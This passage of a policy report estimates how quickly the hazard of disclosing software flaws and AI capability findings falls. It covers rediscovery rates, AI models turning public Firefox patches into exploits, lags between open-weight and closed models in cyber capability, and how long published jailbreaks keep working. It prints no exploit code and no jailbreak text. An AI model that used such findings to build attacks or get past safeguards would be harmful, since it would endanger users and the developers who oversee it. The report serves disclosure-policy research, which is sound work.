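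Anand argues that the 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that few people would find a flaw and attackers would be slow to exploit it, and that it now protects nobody. If ten honest people reported the shop's flaw, others may well have found it without reporting it. He wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and fix it immediately. He also cites Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two Linux flaws that became public long before 90 days were up.

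The shop's flaw is an anecdote, and a rate can't be estimated from it. Anand wrote about it because the number surprised him, and nobody knows how many of his other reports had no duplicates. The flaw was also easy to exploit, and it was in a live website that anyone could probe. The shop left it unfixed for weeks, which gave duplicate reports time to accumulate. This supports quick repairs more than early publication.

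Rediscovery has probably become more common, at least for flaws that widely available models can find. The evidence is the Linux kernel's same-day duplicates, the overlap between Wiz's and Xint's nginx findings, and a rise in rediscovery that Anthropic reports without giving a number. This isn't enough to tell whether the rate for a serious browser flaw has gone from 10% to 15% or to 80%.

A company with a large bounty program could measure how fast the hazard falls without much difficulty. It would need to repeat the count by Herr and colleagues on the reports it received in 2026, recording how many days passed before the first independent duplicate. It could also separate flaws that a common model finds unaided from those it misses. Until somebody publishes such a count, a finder has to choose a rate based on the particular flaw and should say that it is a guess.

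### How soon attackers use a flaw

Security companies measure attackers' speed by "time to exploit", the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, puts the mean for 2025 at an estimated minus seven days, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

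This is a large change, but a negative average doesn't show that attackers used most flaws before they were patched. If attackers begin using nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though vendors patched nine of the ten flaws first. The mean can also be far from the median. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median time before a flaw entered CISA's catalog that fell from 8.5 days to 5, and a mean that fell from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 measured the time to a listing, which can come well after the first attack, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Mandiant's.

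Both sets of figures also leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Some attacks surely escape notice, but the typical published flaw still seems to cause no damage. Most of the hazard comes from a small number of flaws that are both widespread and useful to attackers, and the average understates the hazard of disclosing one of these.

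Publishing a flaw adds less hazard when attacks begin before the patch, but other attackers usually want the flaw too. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups were using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the July 2025 patch, and at least three more began using it afterwards. Rediscovery by one criminal group therefore removes only part of the disclosure hazard, and the rest comes from other groups that would start using the flaw once they heard about it.

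AI probably explains little of the trend up to 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and systemic failures. The experiments of 2026 better indicate what attackers can do now, but they don't measure how often attackers do it.

### Why a published fix is itself a disclosure

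A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was. This is easy with open-source software, because developers usually make the change in a public repository. With closed-source software, an attacker has to reverse-engineer both versions of the compiled program. Either way, the attacker still has to work out why the old code was dangerous and how to exploit it, which used to require rare expertise.

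Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested whether a model could replace that expert. (An N-day is a flaw that already has a public fix.) Given 18 recent Firefox patches and no human help, Claude Mythos Preview built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, also built some, but fewer than Mythos Preview.

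The model produced a working exploit for 44% of the Firefox patches and 38% of the Windows patches. An attacker may need only one. If each fix independently had a 44% chance of yielding an exploit, an update containing five fixes would yield at least one about 95% of the time. Real fixes vary in difficulty and are not independent, but an attacker can choose the easiest. Mozilla published 423 security fixes in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

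Mythos Preview was a restricted model, so few attackers could have used it. In October 2026 the research organization Epoch AI repeated the exercise with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the tests, which focused on the patch gap, the period between Mozilla adding a fix to Firefox's public code and users receiving it.

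For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, Epoch gave the model only the information public on the day of release. The model had up to 48 hours to build an attack that would take a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. It succeeded against all six, once in 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work. Apart from describing the task as a security exercise, Epoch did nothing that would have distinguished it from a real attacker.

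The $1,000 is the cost of each further attack for someone who already has a working setup, and it excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including the cost of a realistic test environment and preliminary trials. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person would also have to pay for some of that preparation or copy it from somebody else.

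The published fixes were also not always enough to build an attack. All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, and this should make similar attacks harder. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a cheap model can start from a public fix to build an attack, but somewhat weaker evidence that hiding the fixes would have prevented the attacks.

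The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch also spent around $100,000 on that attempt. Ament and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. This is fair, but the failure still matters to a finder. Two browsers with similar purposes and weekly updates gave opposite results, so how much a fix reveals depends on the product.

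For software like Firefox, a flaw is effectively disclosed on the day its fix enters the public code, whatever date the finder and vendor have agreed. Exposure is then close to 100%, because users have no update to install. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, move fixes from test versions to the main release faster, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Fewer people can check a private fix before release, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is a week in which attackers can read about a flaw that users cannot repair.

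### What this means for a 90-day wait

Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready helps only while attackers don't know about it. How long they remain unaware depends on the rate of rediscovery. The table below shows the chance that somebody else has found the flaw, using measured rates and a hypothetical rate for a flaw that common AI tools find easily.

| Assumed rate | After 30 days | After 90 days |
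|---|---|---|
| RAND's secret flaws, 0.87% per 90 days | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Chrome, 6.9% a month | 7% | 19% |
| Android, 13.9% a month | 14% | 36% |
| Invented example, 50% a month | 50% | 88% |

The 90-day figures for Chrome and Android are probably too high, because they assume that the first month's rate continues, and people tend to find the easiest flaws first. The duplicate rates that vendors recorded after a year, 10.2% and 21.9%, are probably too low, because counting stops once a flaw is patched.

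At RAND's rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by less than one percentage point and takes away 60 days that the vendor may need, so a long wait is easy to defend. In the invented example, the flaw has only a 12% chance of still being secret on day 90, and for most of the final two months, someone who might attack users probably knows about the flaw while the finder is still keeping it from them. Anthropic's decision to shorten its deadline makes sense if the flaws its models find are closer to the invented example.

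Even then, Anand's conclusion that the 90-day window protects nobody goes too far. The other finders may all be honest, and even if one is a criminal, publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to every other criminal. Rediscovery is mainly a reason to release the patch sooner.

### What it means for the 30 days after a fix

Once the patch is out, waiting to publish the details protects users from attackers who need the finder's explanation, and does nothing against those who can work from the patch. For the first group, the benefit of waiting can be estimated from the half-life. If exposure falls steadily, then a delay of d days after the fix avoids this share of the total time that machines spend vulnerable:

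1 − 2^(−d/h)

When the hazard of disclosure has a half-life of 18.5 days, a 30-day delay avoids about 68% of it, and a 45-day delay about 81%. The extra 15 days help much less than the first 15, which avoid 43%. If a product updates itself and has a half-life of five days, a week's delay avoids 62%, and waiting beyond day 30 gains almost nothing. These percentages exclude machines that nobody ever patches.

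About a third of the systems will still be vulnerable when the details appear on day 30, so publication still carries some risk. How much it increases the danger to those systems depends on how many attackers were still waiting for the details. In 2018, when the mean time to exploit was two months, many probably were. GLM 5.3 needed at most two days to attack each Firefox version, and at that speed an attacker would have had the flaw for about four weeks by day 30.

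The finder's details also help defenders check whether a patch works or look for signs of an earlier break-in. As more attackers become able to work out flaws from patches, withholding the details long after the fix protects fewer people, while defenders still have to do without them. That favors keeping the delay close to the time most users need to install the update, so still about 30 days for company servers and perhaps one or two weeks for a browser that updates itself. A longer delay makes sense for a flaw like the ones Epoch failed to exploit in Chrome, because a detailed explanation might give attackers the part they could not work out from the patch.

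## How fast the hazard of an AI capability finding falls, and when it rises

Disclosing a capability finding becomes less hazardous over time, because attackers eventually get the same capability elsewhere and then have less to learn from the finder. This happens even though no patch can end the hazard, and a developer that restricts its own model can't stop others from building a similar one.

### Falling hazard and growing danger

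The hazard of disclosing an AI capability finding usually falls because the world has become more dangerous, whereas with ordinary software it falls mainly because users install a fix and become safer.

Suppose that in January a lab works out how to make an AI model break into company networks, and that attackers will do $2 million of damage over the next year if the lab keeps quiet and $20 million if it publishes the method. By July, anyone can download a model that does the same thing without special instructions. Attackers will now do $60 million of damage if the lab keeps quiet and $62 million if it publishes. The disclosure hazard has fallen from $18 million to $2 million, so the lab could fairly claim that publishing in July would add little to the danger. The danger itself has not passed, since the damage expected if the lab keeps quiet has risen thirtyfold.

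Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* makes a similar distinction about two real models. Mythos Preview was stronger, but Anthropic controlled who used it. Criminals could run Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 privately and get help with many stages of a break-in. Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

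Criminals learn little from an announcement that a restricted model can build exploits, but it may help a rival developer by showing that the goal is reachable and worth funding. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented its next model, GLM-5.3, as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented. Z.ai might have built the same model without Anthropic's announcement, so this is only a hint that disclosure speeds up imitation. If disclosure does have that effect, announcing a capability may shorten the time defenders have to prepare.

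Most of the fall in hazard comes when an open-weight model gains the capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026. A second closed model gives attackers another possible source, but its developer can still monitor requests and ban users. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer permanently loses those options. The diffusion lag, the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones, is therefore the best available guide to how long the hazard lasts.

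### Measured lags

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score for general ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

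The increase from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. Tech Jacks Solutions gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the newer gap, which includes the older figure. Scores for single models are even less certain. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data it scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, so the range for Kimi K2.6 is consistent with anything from a lag of over eight months to no lag.

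A finder with evidence of a cyber capability needs an estimate of the lag for cyber skills specifically. AISI measured that lag in two ways for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its two strongest open-weight candidates at the time.

Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking encryption. On 70 of these, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

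AISI's long simulations test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for cyber work even when it was new.

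AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the long simulations as weaker evidence, because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. They still matter to a finder, since a real break-in is also a long sequence of steps. But the simulated networks had no defenders on watch, so getting through one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company's network.

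The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. In ExploitBench, one of the tests used, a model receives 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patch for each, and is scored on how far it gets toward a complete attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. About two weeks later NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported a score of 32% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

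*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model's cyber skill by how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skills. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

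| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Models from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attack simulations | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
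| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Cyber, by length of task | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long ones, so an average over many kinds of test will depend on how many of each kind it includes.

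The lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI and CAISI counted back from the day the open-weight model came out, which is when the lag is shortest. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on June 16, but if no better open-weight model had appeared by August 16, the lag would have been six months. Unlike a count from release day, an average over time includes these waits between releases.

Matching an open-weight model to an older closed one also produces jumps in the measured lag. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. An open-weight model that is almost as good as Opus 4.6 may be matched to Opus 4.5, which adds more than two months to its measured lag.

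Public benchmarks probably make the lag look shorter than it is, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software engineering test. AISI, however, did little to get the best possible results out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

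A lag in months doesn't account for price, which affects how many attackers can use a capability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run in one of AISI's simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hardware also limits some attackers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, though anyone can rent a larger machine. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The hazard of disclosure can therefore keep falling for months after the first open-weight release, as more attackers become able to use the capability cheaply and privately.

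### Unreleased models

All of these lags start from the release or announcement of a closed model, but the developer has usually known about the capability for longer. If a lab has the capability k months before announcing it, and open-weight models match it L months after the announcement, the true lag is k + L. For example, if the lab tests privately for three months and the public lag is five months, the lab has the capability eight months before open-weight models do.

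Tech Jacks Solutions concludes that the measured lag is a minimum, because evaluators compare open-weight models only with the closed models that labs choose to release. That seems right for a finder inside a leading lab, although open-weight developers also hold models back while they test them. An outside finder who discovers what a public model can do has no private lead to add to the measured lag, and should use the public figures.

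A lab can also improve a model while withholding it. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An open-weight model that catches up with the April version may therefore still be behind what the lab had in May. In this case the extra lead was probably small, because Anthropic found the later Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

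### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company worried most about the model's ability to turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and combine several of these blocks into a complete attack. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index.

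On a simple reading of the measured lags, that should have given defenders a long time. If open-weight models run four to seven months behind the trend, they should take 11 to 14 months to match a model seven months ahead of it, reaching its level between March and June 2027.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and released the weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it, too, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference that small. On this measure, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months.

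GLM-5.3 also did well on other tests, but how close it came to the leading models varied. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real programs. Mythos Preview had scored 83%, according to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on the model. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, however, the model completed only three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

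Epoch's lag of six to seven months implies a bigger gap than Anthropic's tests do. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building an exploit from a given flaw but is further behind at other cyber tasks. A finder should therefore use the lag for the specific capability they found. Five months may be about right for a method of turning patches into exploits, but a method of running a long attack on a company network might stay out of reach for longer.

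Anthropic sells closed models and had argued for restricting Mythos Preview, so it has an interest in showing that an open-weight competitor is dangerous. But its main finding has outside support. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September 17 assessment, and Epoch used the model to attack six versions of Firefox.

Blanco reports that by October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought the absence of the feared attacks weakened the case for banning open-weight models. It is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. It is also weak evidence about the hazard of disclosure. By October, a detailed account of how Mythos Preview builds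 exploits would have added much less to what attackers could already do than in April, whether or not criminals had started using GLM-5.3.

### How long a jailbreak keeps working

The hazard of publishing a jailbreak can fall much faster, because the developer of a hosted model can block the method for everyone. The hazard lasts from the jailbreak's discovery until the developer has learned of it and stopped it, and learning of it is often the slower step.

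Early jailbreaks could still work months after people had posted them publicly. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers did not test that prompt every day, so it may not have worked throughout, but publication alone had not led to an effective block after eight months.

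More recent results vary by developer. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and kept the most effective one. The model still refused most plainly malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. Old prompts can evidently lose much of their effectiveness on a new model. But FAR.AI's public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A finder can't assume that a jailbreak will become harmless with time, but can check by retesting it on each new version.

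GLM-5.2's refusals didn't protect against much, because attackers could reword their requests. CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused. Publishing a jailbreak adds little hazard if the model will do the dangerous work without one.

A developer can block a jailbreak quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested a method in which a language model writes many variations on a handful of observed attacks and the developer trains a filter on the results. With one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the method cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of about 15 for less familiar variations. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker would keep changing tactics until something worked.

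The Fable 5 case gives a better idea of the time needed in practice. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order, but it had an unusually strong reason to hurry, since it couldn't sell the model in the meantime. Eighteen days is therefore a fair estimate for a motivated developer, but too short for a company that doesn't respond to reports.

The hazard of publishing a jailbreak depends only on whether that method or its variants still work somewhere. Blocking one jailbreak doesn't prevent new ones, but that matters much more for the model's safety than for the hazard of publishing the blocked one. The hazard may have fallen to nearly zero for one model and not at all for another, so a finder should test the method on other companies' models before publishing.

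The hazard of publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may be low from the start, even though nobody can block it on downloaded copies, because a skilled attacker doesn't need it. AISI notes that someone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Publishing one more jailbreak for GLM-5.3 would mostly help people who lack the skill to modify the model or who use a hosted copy. Publication would be more hazardous if the jailbreak also worked on a stronger closed model.

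### Methods that yield more on stronger models

For some findings, waiting makes publication more dangerous. The clearest case is a method of drawing out a model's capabilities, such as a better way of organizing its work or a training recipe. Because a method like this can be applied to other models, the same instructions may let an attacker do more as models improve.

Such methods can have a large effect. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the model retried the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Letting a model work for longer is already a well-known method, so disclosing it creates no hazard. But the result shows how far a model's measured ability can fall short of what it can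 do, and a less obvious method might have a similar effect.

GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built both on the same base model, and every improvement came from the later stages of training, which included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code.

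GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle anyone with the recipe and enough computing power could have made the same improvement to their own copy without waiting for Z.ai. Publishing a detailed recipe like this could be far more hazardous than publishing the resulting model's score, and each new open-weight base model would give attackers something better to use the recipe on.

The other force is that somebody else may find the method too. A simple formula combines the two. Suppose the extra harm that a method makes possible doubles every d months, and the chance that it is still secret halves every r months. The hazard of publishing it after t months is then

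H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d − t/r)

The hazard rises if r is greater than d, meaning that models are improving faster than the secret is getting out. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* finds that since 2024 the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. If the possible harm grows at the same rate, and the method has an even chance of staying secret for a year, the hazard roughly doubles over that year. If the method has an even chance of staying secret for only three months, the hazard falls to about a quarter of its starting value over the same year.

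Harm probably doesn't grow in exact proportion to task length, and nobody has measured r for methods like these. The formula still helps a finder judge whether waiting will make disclosure more or less hazardous. The hazard falls with time if a dozen research groups are about to discover the same method, but it rises if the method is unusual and nobody else is looking for it. A finder who holds back an unusual method for a year to be safe may therefore publish it at a worse time. The choice for such a method may be between publishing soon, while models are still too weak to do much with it, and withholding the dangerous details permanently.

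### Findings about weights that are already public

A finding about an open-weight model can also stay hazardous for a long time. If someone discovers that GLM-5.3 can do something its developer never noticed, every attacker with a copy already has the capability and lacks only the knowledge of it, which publication would supply.

The hazard falls only when attackers discover the capability themselves, defenders fix what it can attack, or better models make it irrelevant. Attackers probably discovered the model's ability to build exploits quickly, because it is an obvious thing to try and Z.ai had advertised the model's cyber scores. Publishing those test results therefore added little hazard. A capability that shows up only with an unusual method could remain unknown for much longer.

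This is a reason to look for dangerous capabilities before the weights are released. At that stage, the developer can respond to a finder's report by changing the model or withholding it, which works much like a fix. After release, the report can only help people prepare. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but critics replied, according to Baptista and Chen, that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model.

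### Biology

The lags for cyber capabilities don't carry over to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, and none of the cyber tests measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Open-weight models are close behind on written science questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a set of science olympiad problems and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, a much smaller gap than on ExploitBench. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

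Even correct answers are only part of what an attacker needs. A model can try an exploit on a copy of the target program, read the error and try again within seconds. Someone working with a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which an open-weight model doesn't provide even though it gives everyone the text at once. A failed experiment can also set them back weeks.

Which of these limits matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but below its threshold for new ones, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. A group that already has a laboratory may lack only the knowledge. The hazard of such a group reading a published finding could fall once an open-weight model can supply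 the same knowledge, much as in cybersecurity. An amateur who lacks the skill may be unable to use either the finding or the model, so publishing the finding may create little hazard from amateurs at first.

The hazard of a published biology finding can rise over time. If laboratory work becomes cheaper or easier to automate, more people will be able to act on instructions published years before. If those instructions are still hard to get elsewhere by then, the hazard will be greater than when the finding was new. Defenders can't respond quickly, because developing a vaccine or a new treatment takes far longer than the month in which a software update can reach most systems. A finder in biology should therefore watch how quickly laboratory skills and materials become available, and shouldn't assume that the hazard ends when a capable open-weight model arrives.

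## Working out a release delay

A finder who knows how fast the hazard is falling still has to choose a publication date. The choice depends partly on the vendor, which may work faster if it knows the flaw is about to become public. Economists have used models of this effect to explain why a deadline can help users even though publishing an unpatched flaw hurts them.

### How a deadline changes the vendor's choice

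Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled how long a body such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw private. In the model, a social planner sets this protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The planner tries to minimize the sum of users' losses from attacks and the vendor's spending on the patch. The vendor pays for the whole patch but bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for society.

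In an invented case, finishing the patch a day sooner costs the vendor $5,000 in overtime, and the vendor bears a tenth of its users' losses. While the flaw is secret, users lose $10,000 a day. A day's overtime would save users twice what it costs, but it would save the vendor only $1,000, so the vendor doesn't pay for it. Once the flaw is public, users lose $200,000 a day and the vendor's share is $20,000, so the overtime is worth paying for. A vendor that knows the publication date in advance will try to finish before it, and if it succeeds, users avoid the $200,000 daily losses.

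The planner therefore makes the protected period shorter than the vendor would like, but usually longer than zero because the vendor needs time to write the patch. In some versions of the model, the patch comes out exactly when the period ends. More time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner can shorten the period further.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that a deadline of this kind works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone rediscovers it, and users can install the patch before attackers turn it into an attack. They think AI is undermining all three conditions. The Firefox experiments support this view, but public records don't show much change yet. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 advisories from the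 Zero Day Initiative and found that the median time from report to fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. The time from disclosure to a known attack hadn't shortened noticeably either. A finder who assumes that every attacker is as fast as the best demonstration will probably overestimate how many can use a flaw.

### A rule for when to publish

The model below is a simple illustration made for this report, and nobody has tested it against data. It leaves out the vendor's reaction to a deadline, so it gives the best delay assuming the fix would arrive on the same day whatever the deadline.

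| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E(t) | Exposure: the share of systems on which the finding still works |
| K(t) | The share of would-be attackers who already have the finding |
| w | The share of harm that a public warning averts |
| a | The harm per day if every system were exposed and every would-be attacker had the finding |
| c | The cost of each day of silence, apart from attacks |

While the finder stays silent, only the attackers who already have the finding can use it, so each day costs aEK + c. After publication every would-be attacker has it, but the warning averts some of the harm, so each day costs aE(1 − w). The finder should publish once a day of publicity costs no more than a day of silence. Dividing both costs by aE and rearranging gives the rule:

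publish once K ≥ 1 − w − c/(aE)

Since K normally rises and E normally falls, the condition stays true once it becomes true, so the best day to publish is the first day it holds.

The value of w depends on what users can do with a warning. It is high for a website plug-in that owners can switch off in a minute, and low for a hospital device that nobody can stop using. The term c includes the work of keeping a secret, such as managing a flood of reports in private, which Stanley complained about. It also includes the protection that defenders lose because they can't check a patch or look for signs of an attack. Attacks by people who already know about the flaw are counted in aEK, and counting them again in c would make the delay too short.

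If silence does no harm (c = 0), a and E drop out, and the finder should publish once K reaches 1 − w. A flaw that could shut down hospitals should then be withheld for as long as one that could deface a few websites, provided that knowledge of both spreads among attackers at the same rate and a warning helps equally. Greater danger raises the stakes but doesn't change the best date, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

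Suppose that half of the would-be attackers get the finding within r days, half of the rest within another r days, and so on. The wait is then r × log₂(1/w):

| Time for half of attackers to get the finding | w = 0.7 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 8 days | 15 days | 26 days |
| 60 days | 31 days | 60 days | 104 days |
| 180 days | 93 days | 180 days | 313 days |

With a 60-day half-time, the finder should publish after about 31 days if a warning would avert 70% of the harm, and after about 104 days if it would avert 30%. What users could do with a warning can matter as much as how soon others will find the flaw, which finders and vendors argue about a great deal.

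### Why 90 days was never about rediscovery alone

At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, K would take about six years to reach 0.3, the point at which a finder with w = 0.7 should publish. At RAND's separate rate for 90-day intervals, it would take about ten years. Ablon warns in slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that the choice of interval can significantly change the rate.

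These rates are only a stand-in for K, but the true rate would have to be about 25 times RAND's to shorten the wait from six years to 90 days. The first month's rate of duplicate reports for Android did not continue. If it had, the wait would be about ten weeks.

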